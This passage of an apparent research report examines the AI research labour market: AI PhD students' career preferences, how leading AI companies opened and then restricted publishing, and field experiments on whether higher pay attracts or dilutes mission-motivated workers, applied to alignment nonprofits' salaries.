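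Both surveys record what students believe about their advisers, and the advisers themselves might answer differently. Sauermann and Roach point out that advisers may also talk most about academia because they know it best. AI may be an exception, since many AI professors write papers with company researchers and can introduce students to them. Few advisers in any field are likely to know much about a small nonprofit institute, so a student may finish a PhD without hearing of one as a possible employer.

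### What AI PhDs said in 2019

*Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) surveyed people who had completed AI dissertations at top US programmes between 2014 and 2018. The report, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, draws on 254 replies, from 11% of those invited.

Respondents could name up to three career tracks that had interested them most at the start of the PhD. About 80% named US academia and 60% named the US private sector, so at least 40% must have been interested in both.

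Between 64% and 70% of respondents considered each of these extremely important in a job: growth opportunities, colleagues and culture, technical challenges, and being able to pursue their own research interests. About half said the same of salary and of social impact. Access to computing and data ranked near the bottom, but the survey ended in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT, and responses could be very different today.

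Of the respondents, 75% said they were likely to consider a future job in academia and 68% one at a large company, compared with 34% for a nonprofit and 31% for government. They rated nonprofits highly for social impact and poorly for pay. Fewer than one in five had heard from a recruiter for a nonprofit or government job, while most had heard from companies or universities. The low interest in nonprofits may therefore be partly due to a lack of recruiting, although Aiken and colleagues caution that more recruiting might not change it.

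Just over half the respondents worked in academia, and academics may have been more willing to answer. Since people were most likely to consider jobs in their own sector, the survey probably overstates how popular universities were.

Graduates' reasons for choosing their first job also differed by nationality. Salary was a main reason for 61% of international graduates working in the US and 41% of US citizens. Immigration was a main reason for 44% of the international graduates and none of the citizens. At least half of the computer science doctorates in CRA's 2025 survey went to international students, so an employer that cannot help with visas may lose many candidates whatever it pays.

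### Where new PhDs go

Graduates' first jobs reflect the openings available as well as their preferences. Among 63 North American computing units that reported every year, industry's share of new US PhDs with known jobs fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Academia's share peaked at 40.1% in 2024 and fell to 33.1% in 2025.

A rise in academic jobs does not necessarily mean that more graduates wanted them, since some may have taken postdocs because companies were hiring fewer people. The figures are also uncertain because some graduates' jobs were unknown. For 2025, industry's share across all responding US departments would have been 72% if all of those graduates had joined companies and 45% if none had.

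According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the number of new AI PhDs in the US and Canada rose 22% between 2022 and 2024. The report describes the share going to industry as flat and attributes all the growth to academia, but these claims conflict, because industry's share must have fallen if all the extra graduates went to academia. Wally Boston's *AI in Academia* (2026), a commentary on the index, gives industry's share as 77% in 2022 and 62.75% in 2024.

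Industry's share probably fell because the number of new AI PhDs grew while companies hired about as many as before, and universities took the additional graduates. Of every 100 new AI PhDs in 2022, 77 went to industry. By 2024 there were 122 new AI PhDs for every 100 in 2022, and 62.75% of them, again about 77, went to industry. It is uncertain whether this continued, since industry's share in computing as a whole recovered in 2025.

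### How quickly intentions can change

Roach and Sauermann measured changes over three years. In *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed US biomedical PhD students and postdocs in March 2025 and found that intentions can also shift within months.

The new US administration had just disrupted federal research funding. Kritika Agarwal's *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future*, published by the Association of American Universities, lists a freeze on nearly all federal grants and loans (later rescinded), cancelled research grants, layoffs at science agencies and new limits on overhead. The government had also begun revoking student visas.

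Azoulay and colleagues asked each person how they felt now and how they had felt six months earlier.

| | Six months earlier | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to stay in academia | 66% | 44% |
| Likely to stay in the US | 93% | 72% |
| Satisfied with or neutral about having pursued a PhD | 92% | 76% |

People upset by the cuts might remember the past as happier than it was. According to Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026), about a quarter of the respondents had answered the satisfaction question before the end of 2024, and their earlier answers showed no sign of this bias. This check doesn't cover the question about staying in academia.

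The low response rate is a bigger concern. The team contacted more than 13,000 people and 916 replied, or about 7%. If the most worried trainees were the most likely to answer, the fall among all of them was smaller than 22 percentage points. Sadun also acknowledged that people do not always act on their intentions.

Unlike Roach and Sauermann, Azoulay and colleagues asked how likely people were to stay, so the answers reflect both what respondents wanted and what they thought was possible. Many may have wanted an academic career as much as ever but doubted that anyone would fund it. A secure grant could reassure them, but it would do little for people who had lost interest in basic research.

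### When an offer could matter

Early in a PhD, four in five students find a faculty career attractive, and it is hard to predict which sector they will end up in. *Navigating the path to a biomedical science career* reports that preferences often shift in the third year, which fits the large changes Roach and Sauermann saw between the first or second year and the fourth or fifth. Many students have decided by the end of the PhD. In *A Retrospective Analysis of Career Outcomes in Neuroscience*, people who later left research-focused academia recalled that, by graduation, they were already most interested in the kind of job they now held, though their present jobs may have affected their memories.

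Some people remain open to either career after the PhD. *Factors That Influence Career Choice among Different Populations of Neuroscience Trainees*, which covers 1,479 neuroscientists with PhDs, found that average interest in faculty research fell during the PhD and kept falling afterwards, so an offer made to a postdoc can still affect their choice.

The second to fourth years of a PhD look like the best time to influence a student's choice of sector, particularly for students with a mild preference for academia. In the 2017 study, nearly 40% of those who had first rated a faculty career "attractive" lost interest, compared with 22% of those who had rated it "extremely attractive". If a fellowship prevented half of these losses, about 20 more in every 100 students in the first group would stay interested, and about 11 more in every 100 in the second. By comparison, in the earlier example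 of retention grants for academics over 40, only about three in 100 would have left without a grant. However, many of the students who stayed interested would never get a faculty post.

Roach and Sauermann suggest that internships may teach students more about other careers than workshops do, but they did not test this. Simply comparing interns with other students would not show whether they are right, because students who apply to spend a summer at Google probably already lean towards industry. Students who let a company fund their PhD probably do too.

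These surveys asked about sectors, not research topics. Students may have to settle on a topic before they choose a sector, because research assistants usually work on a project their adviser already has money for. A funder who wants a student to write a dissertation on alignment may need to reach the student or the adviser in the first two years, well before the student chooses between a university and a company.

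## Freedom to publish as a recruiting tool at AI companies

For about ten years, the leading AI companies let their researchers publish, even though rivals could read the results. They did this partly to compete with universities for people who valued publishing. Most of these companies have since become more secretive.

### Why a company lets rivals read its results

One reason companies let researchers publish is to recruit them. Suppose a laboratory employs 500 researchers who would each demand $400,000 a year if they could not publish. If the 13% pay discount that Stern estimated for non-academic jobs applied to them, letting them publish would save the company about $26 million a year. A single training technique could be worth more than that to a rival, so the company should withhold that paper and publish the rest. If recruitment is the motive, secrecy should begin with the results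 closest to a product and spread as the product earns more.

Papers also give a company a good reputation with customers, investors and governments. A company that publishes for this reason is likely to hold back unflattering results even if rivals couldn't use them, and it needs papers less once it has a famous product.

A third benefit of publishing is the access to outside science that Stern described. Academics also test and improve the methods a company publishes. Such help is worth less to a company well ahead of everyone else, so the leader should restrict publishing first and its followers should stay open for longer.

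Companies can also gain when outsiders build on their tools. Google released TensorFlow in 2015 and Facebook released PyTorch in 2017, both free software for building neural networks. Outside programmers then improved the tools, and new employees already knew how to use them. This incentive applies more to releasing code and models than to publishing papers, and it weakens when a company wants to sell what it has been giving away.

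### How the companies opened up

Google started Google Brain in 2011 and bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. According to Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, DeepMind's early premise was that staff would only do research, without having to make money. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) attributes that freedom to Google's money. By 2022, DeepMind was producing 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, more than Microsoft, Stanford or Berkeley.

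Facebook, now Meta, hired Yann LeCun in December 2013 to set up its AI laboratory, later known as FAIR. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for recognising images, kept a part-time professorship at New York University. His laboratory routinely published its papers and code.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that had to compete with both companies for researchers. In its founding announcement, it promised that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work". Apple had kept its AI research secret until December 2016, when its new director of AI research, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, told a conference audience that its researchers could publish. The company's first paper appeared that month.

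Apple's decision to let its researchers publish is probably the clearest sign that companies used publishing to recruit, because Apple already had a famous brand and was not trying to get outsiders to adopt its AI software. But Apple may also have wanted academics' help, and the announcement alone doesn't show whether it then hired better people or paid them less.

### How they closed

OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". In 2019, it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months, citing the risk of misuse. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, it left out the model's size, hardware and training method, giving competition and safety as its reasons. Outsiders can't easily separate these two reasons, because the same technical details could help both a rival and someone who wanted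 to misuse the technology.

According to the *Research and Development* chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size, dataset size or training time of several of their largest systems.

The Financial Times, which spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported in April 2025 that the company had made it harder to publish (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The new rules included tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026). DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

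An embargo is a compromise between recruitment and secrecy, since researchers still get credit for their work unless someone else publishes first. Another part of the Financial Times report fits the reputation motive better. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The decision to withhold the OpenAI work is harder to explain, though DeepMind may have wanted to avoid retaliation.

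Meta stayed open for longer, as might be expected of a company behind the leaders. It released its Llama language models from 2023, but in July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released. Press reports that autumn described friction at FAIR over an extra review of its papers. In November, LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company. He had argued for years that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, while Meta was spending heavily on them, so he had reasons to leave even if the publication rules had stayed the same.

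Stanford University (2025) describes a yearly index that scores AI companies on transparency. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

### Papers, weights and code

Companies can publish a paper, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which let others run the model) or the code, and they often release one without the others. OpenAI published its GPT-2 paper months before it released the full weights. Meta released Llama 4's weights in 2025 without a technical report. Google has continued to release weights while restricting papers. Its open Gemma 4 models come from the same research as Gemini 3, one of its main commercial models, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*.

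Code has become easier to get, at least for work that companies publish. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences for seven kinds of documentation, including code, data and hardware. Until 2017, purely academic papers were usually better documented than papers with a company author, but since 2018 the reverse has usually been true. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now publish mainly work that no longer gives them an advantage, in which case they lose little by sharing the code too.

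Papers probably matter most for recruitment. A paper gives its authors a result that other employers can judge, whereas released weights mainly help the people who use them. A company can therefore be known for openness for releasing its models and still give its scientists little freedom to publish.

### Counting company papers

Coakley and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one company author has fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021. They write that the number of these papers fell too, but their graph shows only percentages, and the five conferences published about twice as many papers in 2024 (12,026) as in 2020 (5,921). If the companies' share had dropped from 30% to 20%, for example, their papers would still have increased from about 1,780 to 2,410.

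Other counts are also mixed. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* reports that industry funding of AI papers declined after 2020, and suggests that companies are turning to cheaper and faster outlets than conferences. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found that company papers rose steeply from 2016 at EMNLP, a leading language-processing conference. Across all the venues it covered, about 28% of papers had a company author, but under 3% had only company authors. Most papers counted as company papers are therefore joint work with outside researchers, which may continue while a company keeps its own projects secret.

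In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted generative AI papers from five companies and six universities, crediting each institution in proportion to its share of authors. Output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024 at Google DeepMind, but also at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, and the universities had no new secrecy rules. The five conferences in Coakley's data published 36% more papers in 2024 than in 2023, so the database that Strauss and colleagues used may have been missing many recent papers. DeepMind's larger fall is stronger evidence that secrecy rules reduced publishing, although the company was also moving staff onto Gemini at the time.

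Google's own figures are more recent. Google Research's *Google at ICLR 2025* (2025) reported over 125 papers at the ICLR conference, and its *Google at ICLR 2026* (2026) reported over 95, about a quarter fewer, though one drop at one conference could be chance. Google's figures for NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, cover different things each year. Google DeepMind (2023) counted more than 180 of its own papers, including workshop papers, while Google Research's *Google at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) counted over 175 accepted papers from all of Google, about 3% of the 5,290 that NeurIPS (2025) accepted.

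Google still publishes many papers, which is more consistent with selective withholding than with a general ban on publishing. But publication counts don't measure the value of the papers it withholds.

### Did researchers leave or get paid more?

If researchers accepted lower pay in exchange for the freedom to publish, a company that takes that freedom away should have to pay them more, lose those who value it most, or both. By Stern's estimate, a researcher on $400,000 would need about $60,000 more to accept a ban, which would be hard to detect among offers that run into millions. An engineer quoted in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) says Google did give some DeepMind staff large retention and equity bonuses. An earlier round of extra pay came while Meta was making aggressive offers, so competition explains it at least as well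 as the publication rules do.

Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve of these workers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired only about two. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. But the ratio can also fall because a company hires fewer people, even if no more of them leave. Google had also merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023 and made Gemini the laboratory's priority.

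Of those who left DeepMind in the year before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta and OpenAI had the two lowest transparency scores in Stanford's comparison, so researchers who moved there were probably not looking for more freedom to publish. Some may still have left because of the new rules. Someone who accepted lower pay at DeepMind in order to publish has no reason to keep accepting it once that freedom is gone, and may go to whichever company pays most.

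A better test would compare DeepMind's teams, because the embargo applied to generative AI. Specialists in language and multimodal models made up 19.2% of those who left in that year but 15.6% of those who joined, while DeepMind gained people in robotics and in machine learning for science. This pattern fits the idea that researchers left over publication limits, but it also fits poaching, because language model specialists are the people rivals most want to hire.

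Departures from the team behind AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, suggest another cause. Thirteen of the 29 named authors of its 2021 paper have left, or about 11% a year. Their best-known work was public, but DeepMind reassigned most of the original authors in the year before July 2026, some of them to Gemini projects. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Losing control over what they worked on may have mattered more to these scientists than limits on publishing.

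The DeepMind staff Nolan interviewed for her earlier article gave other reasons for the departures: cash offers, frustration at being behind, and the hope of getting rich from shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. They also described burnout. Alex Turner, who worked on safety, resigned over Google's contract with the Pentagon.

Secrecy may even help a company recruit. Researchers could learn how the best models worked by reading when companies published their methods, but now they have to join one of the companies to find out, and only company staff can experiment freely on the largest models. The Information (2026) reported a constant line of young AI PhDs at OpenAI's booth at a major conference in July 2026. OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year since 2022, compared with 27% at DeepMind, though OpenAI started from a much smaller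 base.

Publishing may also have mattered less to recruits than the companies' promises suggest. Akcigit and colleagues measured a 65% fall in researchers' papers after moves to industry between 2004 and 2018, mostly before the companies began restricting publication. And many industry-minded PhD candidates in Sauermann and Roach's survey did not mind giving up publishing.

### What companies still publish about safety

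Some journalists report that the companies' remaining papers lean towards safety. In data from Strauss and colleagues, safety and reliability made up 16% of company papers on generative AI and 12% of university papers. The difference is small, the category is broad enough to include privacy and bias, and the data stop in March 2025. Company work on alignment and on testing models grew markedly over the period.

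Companies have good reasons to publish safety papers more freely than other research. A method for detecting deceptive models helps a rival's sales less than a cheaper training method does, and publishing it makes the company look responsible. OpenAI predicted this difference in its 2018 charter, writing that sharing safety research would become more important as other publishing declined.

A company can therefore offer safety researchers a freedom to publish that it denies to capabilities researchers. Ana, the invented professor, might have to give up publishing if she trained language models at a company, but on its alignment team she might keep most of that freedom and gain a higher salary and better computers. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced he was joining OpenAI's safety division minutes after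 winning his field's most prestigious award. His choice shows that such teams can attract people with excellent academic prospects, though it doesn't show how much publishing mattered to him.

Companies probably restrict this freedom when a paper would embarrass them. Strauss and colleagues found 53 university papers and eight company papers on misinformation and related abuses such as phishing, although universities produced little more than twice as many papers on generative AI overall. Companies may lack interest in the subject or may be withholding results. In either case, a grant that guarantees the right to publish offers more to a researcher who studies the harms of products already on sale than to one whose alignment papers a company would gladly release.

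## Whether higher pay attracts or dilutes mission-motivated researchers

Heyes's argument about nurses implies that an alignment institute could harm itself by raising salaries, because higher pay might attract people who care less about the work. Three field experiments have tested this idea. In each, recruiters advertised the same public-service job differently in different places, and economists measured who applied.

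### Higher wages in Mexico

In 2011, the Mexican government hired 350 community development agents to work with local authorities on public services in poor and violent areas. The programme randomly assigned 65 recruitment sites to advertise a wage of 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) and 41 to advertise 3,750 pesos, according to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of economists who run such experiments. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) studied the results in *Strengthening State Capabilities*. Applicants had earned an average of 4,276 pesos in their last job, which was between the two advertised wages.

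Applicants sat a three-hour exam that tested intelligence, personality and motivation for public service. Those from the high-wage sites scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the IQ test and 0.09 standard deviations higher on motivation. They had also earned 22% more in their previous jobs. If scores follow a bell curve, the average high-wage applicant would rank at about the 58th percentile of low-wage applicants for IQ and the 54th for motivation. The difference in motivation is small, but it is the opposite of what Heyes predicted.

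Job applicants have a reason to exaggerate their public spirit in an entrance exam. This would bias the comparison only if those attracted by the higher wage exaggerated more. That is possible, since they also scored higher on the IQ test and may have been better at guessing which answers would look good.

The programme then offered posts to randomly chosen applicants who had passed an IQ threshold. About 43% of people offered the low wage accepted, compared with 58% of those offered the high wage. Every extra ten kilometres between home and work lowered acceptance by 2.7 percentage points at the low wage but made almost no difference at the high wage.

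Dal Bó and colleagues estimate a labour supply elasticity of about 2, so a 10% raise increases the number of people willing to take the job by about 20%. Suppose this also held for an alignment institute that pays ten researchers $100,000 each. To hire an eleventh, it would have to raise everyone's pay by about 5%, so the extra researcher would cost about $154,000 a year.

The study measured who applied and who accepted, but not how well they did the job.

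### Career prospects in Zambia

In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) tracked recruits after they started work. In 2010, Zambia created a government post for community health assistants, who visit households in remote areas and refer people to clinics. The recruitment poster emphasised the chance to rise to better-paid posts, such as nurse or clinical officer, in a randomly chosen half of 48 districts, and serving the community in the rest. Neither version mentioned a wage.

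All the recruits then trained together for a year and received the same information about promotion, so differences in their later performance should come from who applied and was chosen, not from different incentives on the job.

Local panels interviewed nearly five applicants for each post. Ashraf and colleagues scored applicants' concern for the community by asking whether they expected to stay there and how much they felt its interests overlapped with their own.

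| | Career poster | Community poster |
|---|---|---|
| Exam score, all interviewed | 24.8 | 23.3 |
| Exam score, chosen by panels | 27.2 | 25.6 |
| Concern for community, all interviewed | 2.34 | 2.51 |
| Concern for community, chosen by panels | 2.55 | 2.55 |

The career poster attracted applicants with better exam results and, on average, less concern for the community. The difference in concern could be due to chance (p = 0.24), and it disappeared among the applicants the panels chose.

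Ashraf and colleagues explain this with a model in which more capable people have better alternatives. Someone who could earn much more elsewhere will apply only if they care a lot about the work, while someone with poor alternatives may apply just because it is a good job. The uncommitted people whom career prospects attract are therefore mostly less capable, and the panels rarely hired less capable applicants.

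Assistants hired through the career poster made 29% more household visits over 18 months than the other group, or 94 more than its average of 319. In the communities they served, the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower. Both groups reported working similar hours, so the career group seems to have organised its time better. Exam scores and the other traits that Ashraf and colleagues measured explain less than half of the difference in visits.

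The ambitious recruits did not leave sooner. About 18% of all the assistants had stopped recording visits after their compulsory first year, with no clear difference between the groups. By 2019, only five of the original 307 had applied for training towards a higher post. However, these recruits had few other options, since over half of the people qualified to apply had no paid work, whereas an ambitious alignment researcher might get an offer from OpenAI within a year.

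### High advertised earnings in Uganda

*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) found that the promise of money can drive committed people away. BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting women in rural Uganda as part-time health promoters. The promoters visited households, gave health advice, checked on pregnant women and new mothers, and sold products such as soap and cooking oil. They received no salary and earned only the profit on what they sold.

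Because profits vary widely, BRAC could truthfully advertise the job in several ways. J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* describes three leaflets. The first advertised earnings of at least 7,000 shillings a month (about $2), the second up to 30,000 (about $9) and the third up to 200,000 (about $59). The leaflets changed what candidates expected to earn, but not what the job paid.

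The 200,000-shilling leaflet attracted about three applicants per post, compared with two for the 7,000-shilling leaflet. But *Essays in Development Economics* (Deserranno 2015), an earlier version of the study, reports that women who had volunteered in health care were 36% less likely to apply when they saw the highest figure, while women who had never volunteered were three times as likely to.

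BRAC chose one promoter for each community, and its guidelines favoured candidates who valued the job's effect on the community. Even so, when promoters could donate privately to a health charity, those recruited with the highest pay figure gave 55% less than those recruited with the lowest. They also did fewer checks on mothers. About a third of them quit within two years, compared with about a fifth of those recruited with the lowest figure.

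To find out why, Deserranno showed the leaflets to more than 6,800 women in other communities and asked some of them what they thought of the job. About 47% of those who saw the highest pay figure thought people did the job mainly to earn money, compared with 40% of those who saw the lowest. Seeing the highest figure also led them to expect promoters to spend more of their time selling.

Disappointment probably explains some of the resignations, because women who had read about 200,000 shillings were more likely to earn less than they expected. When Deserranno adjusted for differences in social motivation, the gap in resignations shrank by 40%. An employer that actually paid the higher amount might lose fewer people.

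### Why the results differ

In Mexico, the high wage was a third more than the low one, and both were fairly close to what applicants had earned in their last jobs. In Uganda, the highest pay figure was nearly 29 times the lowest, and candidates weren't familiar with the job or with BRAC. People who don't know what a job involves may guess from the pay, and a woman who wanted to help her neighbours could reasonably conclude from a leaflet mentioning 200,000 shillings that BRAC wanted saleswomen.

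The people whom higher pay could attract also differed between Mexico and Uganda. Mexico's higher wage brought in people with better-paid jobs, who were at least as public-spirited as the rest. This matches the last row of the table in the theory section, where low pay keeps out motivated people with good alternatives. Deserranno suggests that the Ugandan candidates were too similar in education and income for higher pay to attract a much more able group.

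Selection also mattered. The Zambian panels had enough candidates to avoid the less committed ones, while BRAC usually had only two or three candidates and could not choose committed women who had not applied.

AI researchers resemble the Mexican and Zambian applicants more than the Ugandan ones in that their outside offers vary enormously. A well-known alignment institute could probably raise salaries without changing what people think it does. A new institute that offered laboratory-level pay might have BRAC's problem, because applicants could mistake it for another company that builds models and describes them as safe. A detailed description of its research would reduce that risk. BRAC instead responded to the study by playing down the earnings and emphasising that the role is voluntary. Deserranno did not test whether a clearer description of the health work would have let BRAC advertise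 high earnings without losing committed candidates.

### Money and social purpose among skilled workers

Guzman, Oh and Sen (2020), in *What Motivates Innovative Entrepreneurs?*, studied founders and managers of young technology companies, who are closer to machine learning researchers than rural health workers are. They worked with an MIT competition for start-ups that use technology to create economic opportunity. Emails to about 12,500 people emphasised the chance to do good, more than $1.6 million in prize money, or simply the technology.

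Similar emails then went to 802 chief executives who had registered but not yet finished the application, which took at least two hours. The table compares responses to the money and technology messages with responses to the social message.

| | Money message | Technology message |
|---|---|---|
| Men, number of clicks | +55% | +19% |
| Women, number of clicks | −31% | −25% |
| Men, odds of applying | +97% | +85% |
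| Women, odds of applying | −24% | −33% |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of men applied after the social message, 97% higher odds would mean about 46% applied after the money message.

Women responded more to the social message and men less, but neither group responded very differently to the money and technology messages. Mentioning the prize did not seem to put off socially minded people. In the email experiment, people in places where surveys find more altruism also preferred the social message, while people in less altruistic places preferred the money message.

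How an alignment employer describes its mission may affect who applies at least as much as whether it mentions pay. But clicking on an email about a prize is much easier than changing jobs. The differences between men and women are also averages across large groups, so they don't show what any one person wants.

Other studies estimate how much social purpose is worth to workers in pay. In an experiment for *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up their own firm and found that advertising its work as socially oriented increased applications by 25%, about as much as a 36% raise would have. In *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, Krueger, Metzger and Wu found in Swedish employment records that workers earned about 9% less in more environmentally sustainable sectors, and that the gap was larger for skilled workers.

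The average discount in Sweden, 9%, would take $36,000 off a $400,000 salary. A nonprofit institute that pays $120,000 is asking someone who could earn $400,000 to take a 70% discount. Some people will accept that, but the Swedish average gives little idea how many.

### The bidding of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Meta began hiring for a new laboratory devoted to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. Much of what outsiders know about its offers comes from anonymous sources or rivals. That June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was exaggerating, that only a few senior people could get that much, and that the money was not simply a signing bonus.

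According to Sanders and Schneier, the researcher who reportedly received the $250 million package mentioned at the start had co-founded a start-up that trains AI agents to use computers. Press reports named him as Matt Deitke and said he had turned down about $125 million before Meta doubled its offer. If so, his first refusal showed that he could get a better offer, not that he was committed to his start-up.

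Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly refused a pay package from Meta that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta said this description was wrong. Tulloch joined Meta that October, and his final terms are not public.

Totals like these usually combine salary, bonuses and shares over several years. They aren't guaranteed, because their value depends on the share price and on whether the person stays at the company.

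Google responded by giving some DeepMind researchers special stock options that vest faster than usual, according to Kahn (2026) in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*. Shares and options usually vest in stages, which means employees earn them over time and lose whatever has not vested when they leave.

Faster vesting makes an offer more attractive but gives the employee less reason to stay later. Someone who receives $8 million in equity that vests evenly over four years would forfeit $4 million by leaving after two. If the same equity vested over two years, they would forfeit nothing by leaving then. Google would have to keep making new grants to give them the same reason to stay.

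In June 2026, two of DeepMind's best-known researchers announced within about 48 hours of each other that they were leaving. Noam Shazeer, who had helped build Google's first chatbot based on a large language model, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. When Kahn wrote about the moves, neither man had publicly explained his reasons, and Kahn gives no figures for their new pay.

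Kahn doubts that money was the main reason Shazeer and Jumper changed employers. Shazeer had probably already made hundreds of millions of dollars in 2024, when he returned to Google and it reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license technology from his start-up, Character.ai. Kahn had interviewed Jumper many times and did not think he seemed mainly interested in money, and Anthropic was planning more work in biology. But Kahn also notes that both men could become far richer if their new employers go public. His explanation is plausible, particularly for Jumper, because DeepMind seemed to be making science a lower priority, but it is a journalist's inference.

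Retention figures are also hard to interpret. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Many people credit Anthropic's result to its focus on safety, but DeepMind did almost as well, perhaps partly because it reportedly barred some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year after they left. The figures also cover all kinds of employees, not just researchers, and mostly predate Meta's largest offers.

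### What a refusal reveals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in mid-2025 that many of his staff had turned down offers from Meta because they believed in Anthropic's mission. They also had a financial reason to stay. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September, so its shares roughly tripled in value in six months, ignoring dilution from newly issued shares.

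Suppose Farah, an invented Anthropic researcher, has shares worth $20 million that will vest over the next four years, and Meta offers her a guaranteed $40 million for the same period. The example leaves out her salary. In the model from the theory section, θ now measures how much better Anthropic is than Meta apart from pay. The table shows the lowest θ at which she would refuse Meta's offer.

| What Farah expects her shares to do | Expected value if she stays | Lowest θ at which she refuses |
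|---|---|---|
| Keep their value | $20 million | 0.69 |
| Double | $40 million | 0 |
| Triple | $60 million | −0.41 |

If Farah expects her shares to triple, she might refuse Meta even if she would rather work there. A cautious person would value risky shares at less than their expected price, so the true thresholds are somewhat higher. But even a high θ would not prove that she cares about safety, because θ also reflects how she feels about her colleagues, her commute and Mark Zuckerberg.

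Accepting Meta's offer wouldn't prove that a researcher lacks a sense of mission. As Heyes's distinction implies, she might use the money to fund other people's alignment research.

A refusal is better evidence of someone's motives when they would gain nothing financially by staying, as with most academics. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026) is a first-person account by Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who have both watched friends and colleagues leave for the laboratories. They worry that knowledge of AI is becoming concentrated in what they call the "Silicon Tower", and that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the laboratories build.

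Chandar and Frazier acknowledge that laboratory staff benefit from using models months ahead of any the public can use. They cite OpenAI's claim that AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day worked by its median researcher.

This account comes from two people, who may not have given all their reasons publicly. People who turn down a laboratory job because their children are settled in school are unlikely to write an article about it, so published accounts probably overstate the role of principle. Still, the account suggests that some academics see independence from the laboratories as part of their mission. A company cannot provide that independence by raising its offer, but a university post or an outside grant can preserve it.

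### The dispute over nonprofit salaries

Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, have long argued about whether good causes should pay well. Donors in the movement have funded much of the early work on AI alignment. The argument intensified in 2022, when rapidly increasing funding let many of the movement's organisations spend more.

Supporters of high salaries argue that low pay limits recruitment to people who can afford it. A recent graduate with no debts may accept $70,000, but a senior engineer with two children and a mortgage probably won't, however much they worry about AI. Supporters also point out that salary is often small compared with the value of the work. If a funder would pay $1 million a year for what a research leader produces, losing that person to save $100,000 in salary loses more value than it saves.

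Critics worry that higher pay will also attract people who join for the money, and who may leave when a company offers more or adopt whatever opinions seem to please donors. George Rosenfeld argued in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (2022) that generous spending could damage effective altruism's reputation and its members' judgement. High salaries also leave less money to hire more people, and they can turn away small donors who earn less than the staff they support.

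Some organisations compromise, such as Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley that runs an online forum widely used by alignment researchers. It has described a policy of paying its staff about 30% less than they could earn in industry. Someone with an outside offer of $400,000 would get $280,000, and would need a θ of at least 0.36 to accept. Because the salary rises with the outside offer, everyone gives up the same share of what they could earn. If the salary were $120,000 for everyone, someone who could earn $130,000 elsewhere would give up about 8%, while someone who could earn $400,000 would give up 70%.

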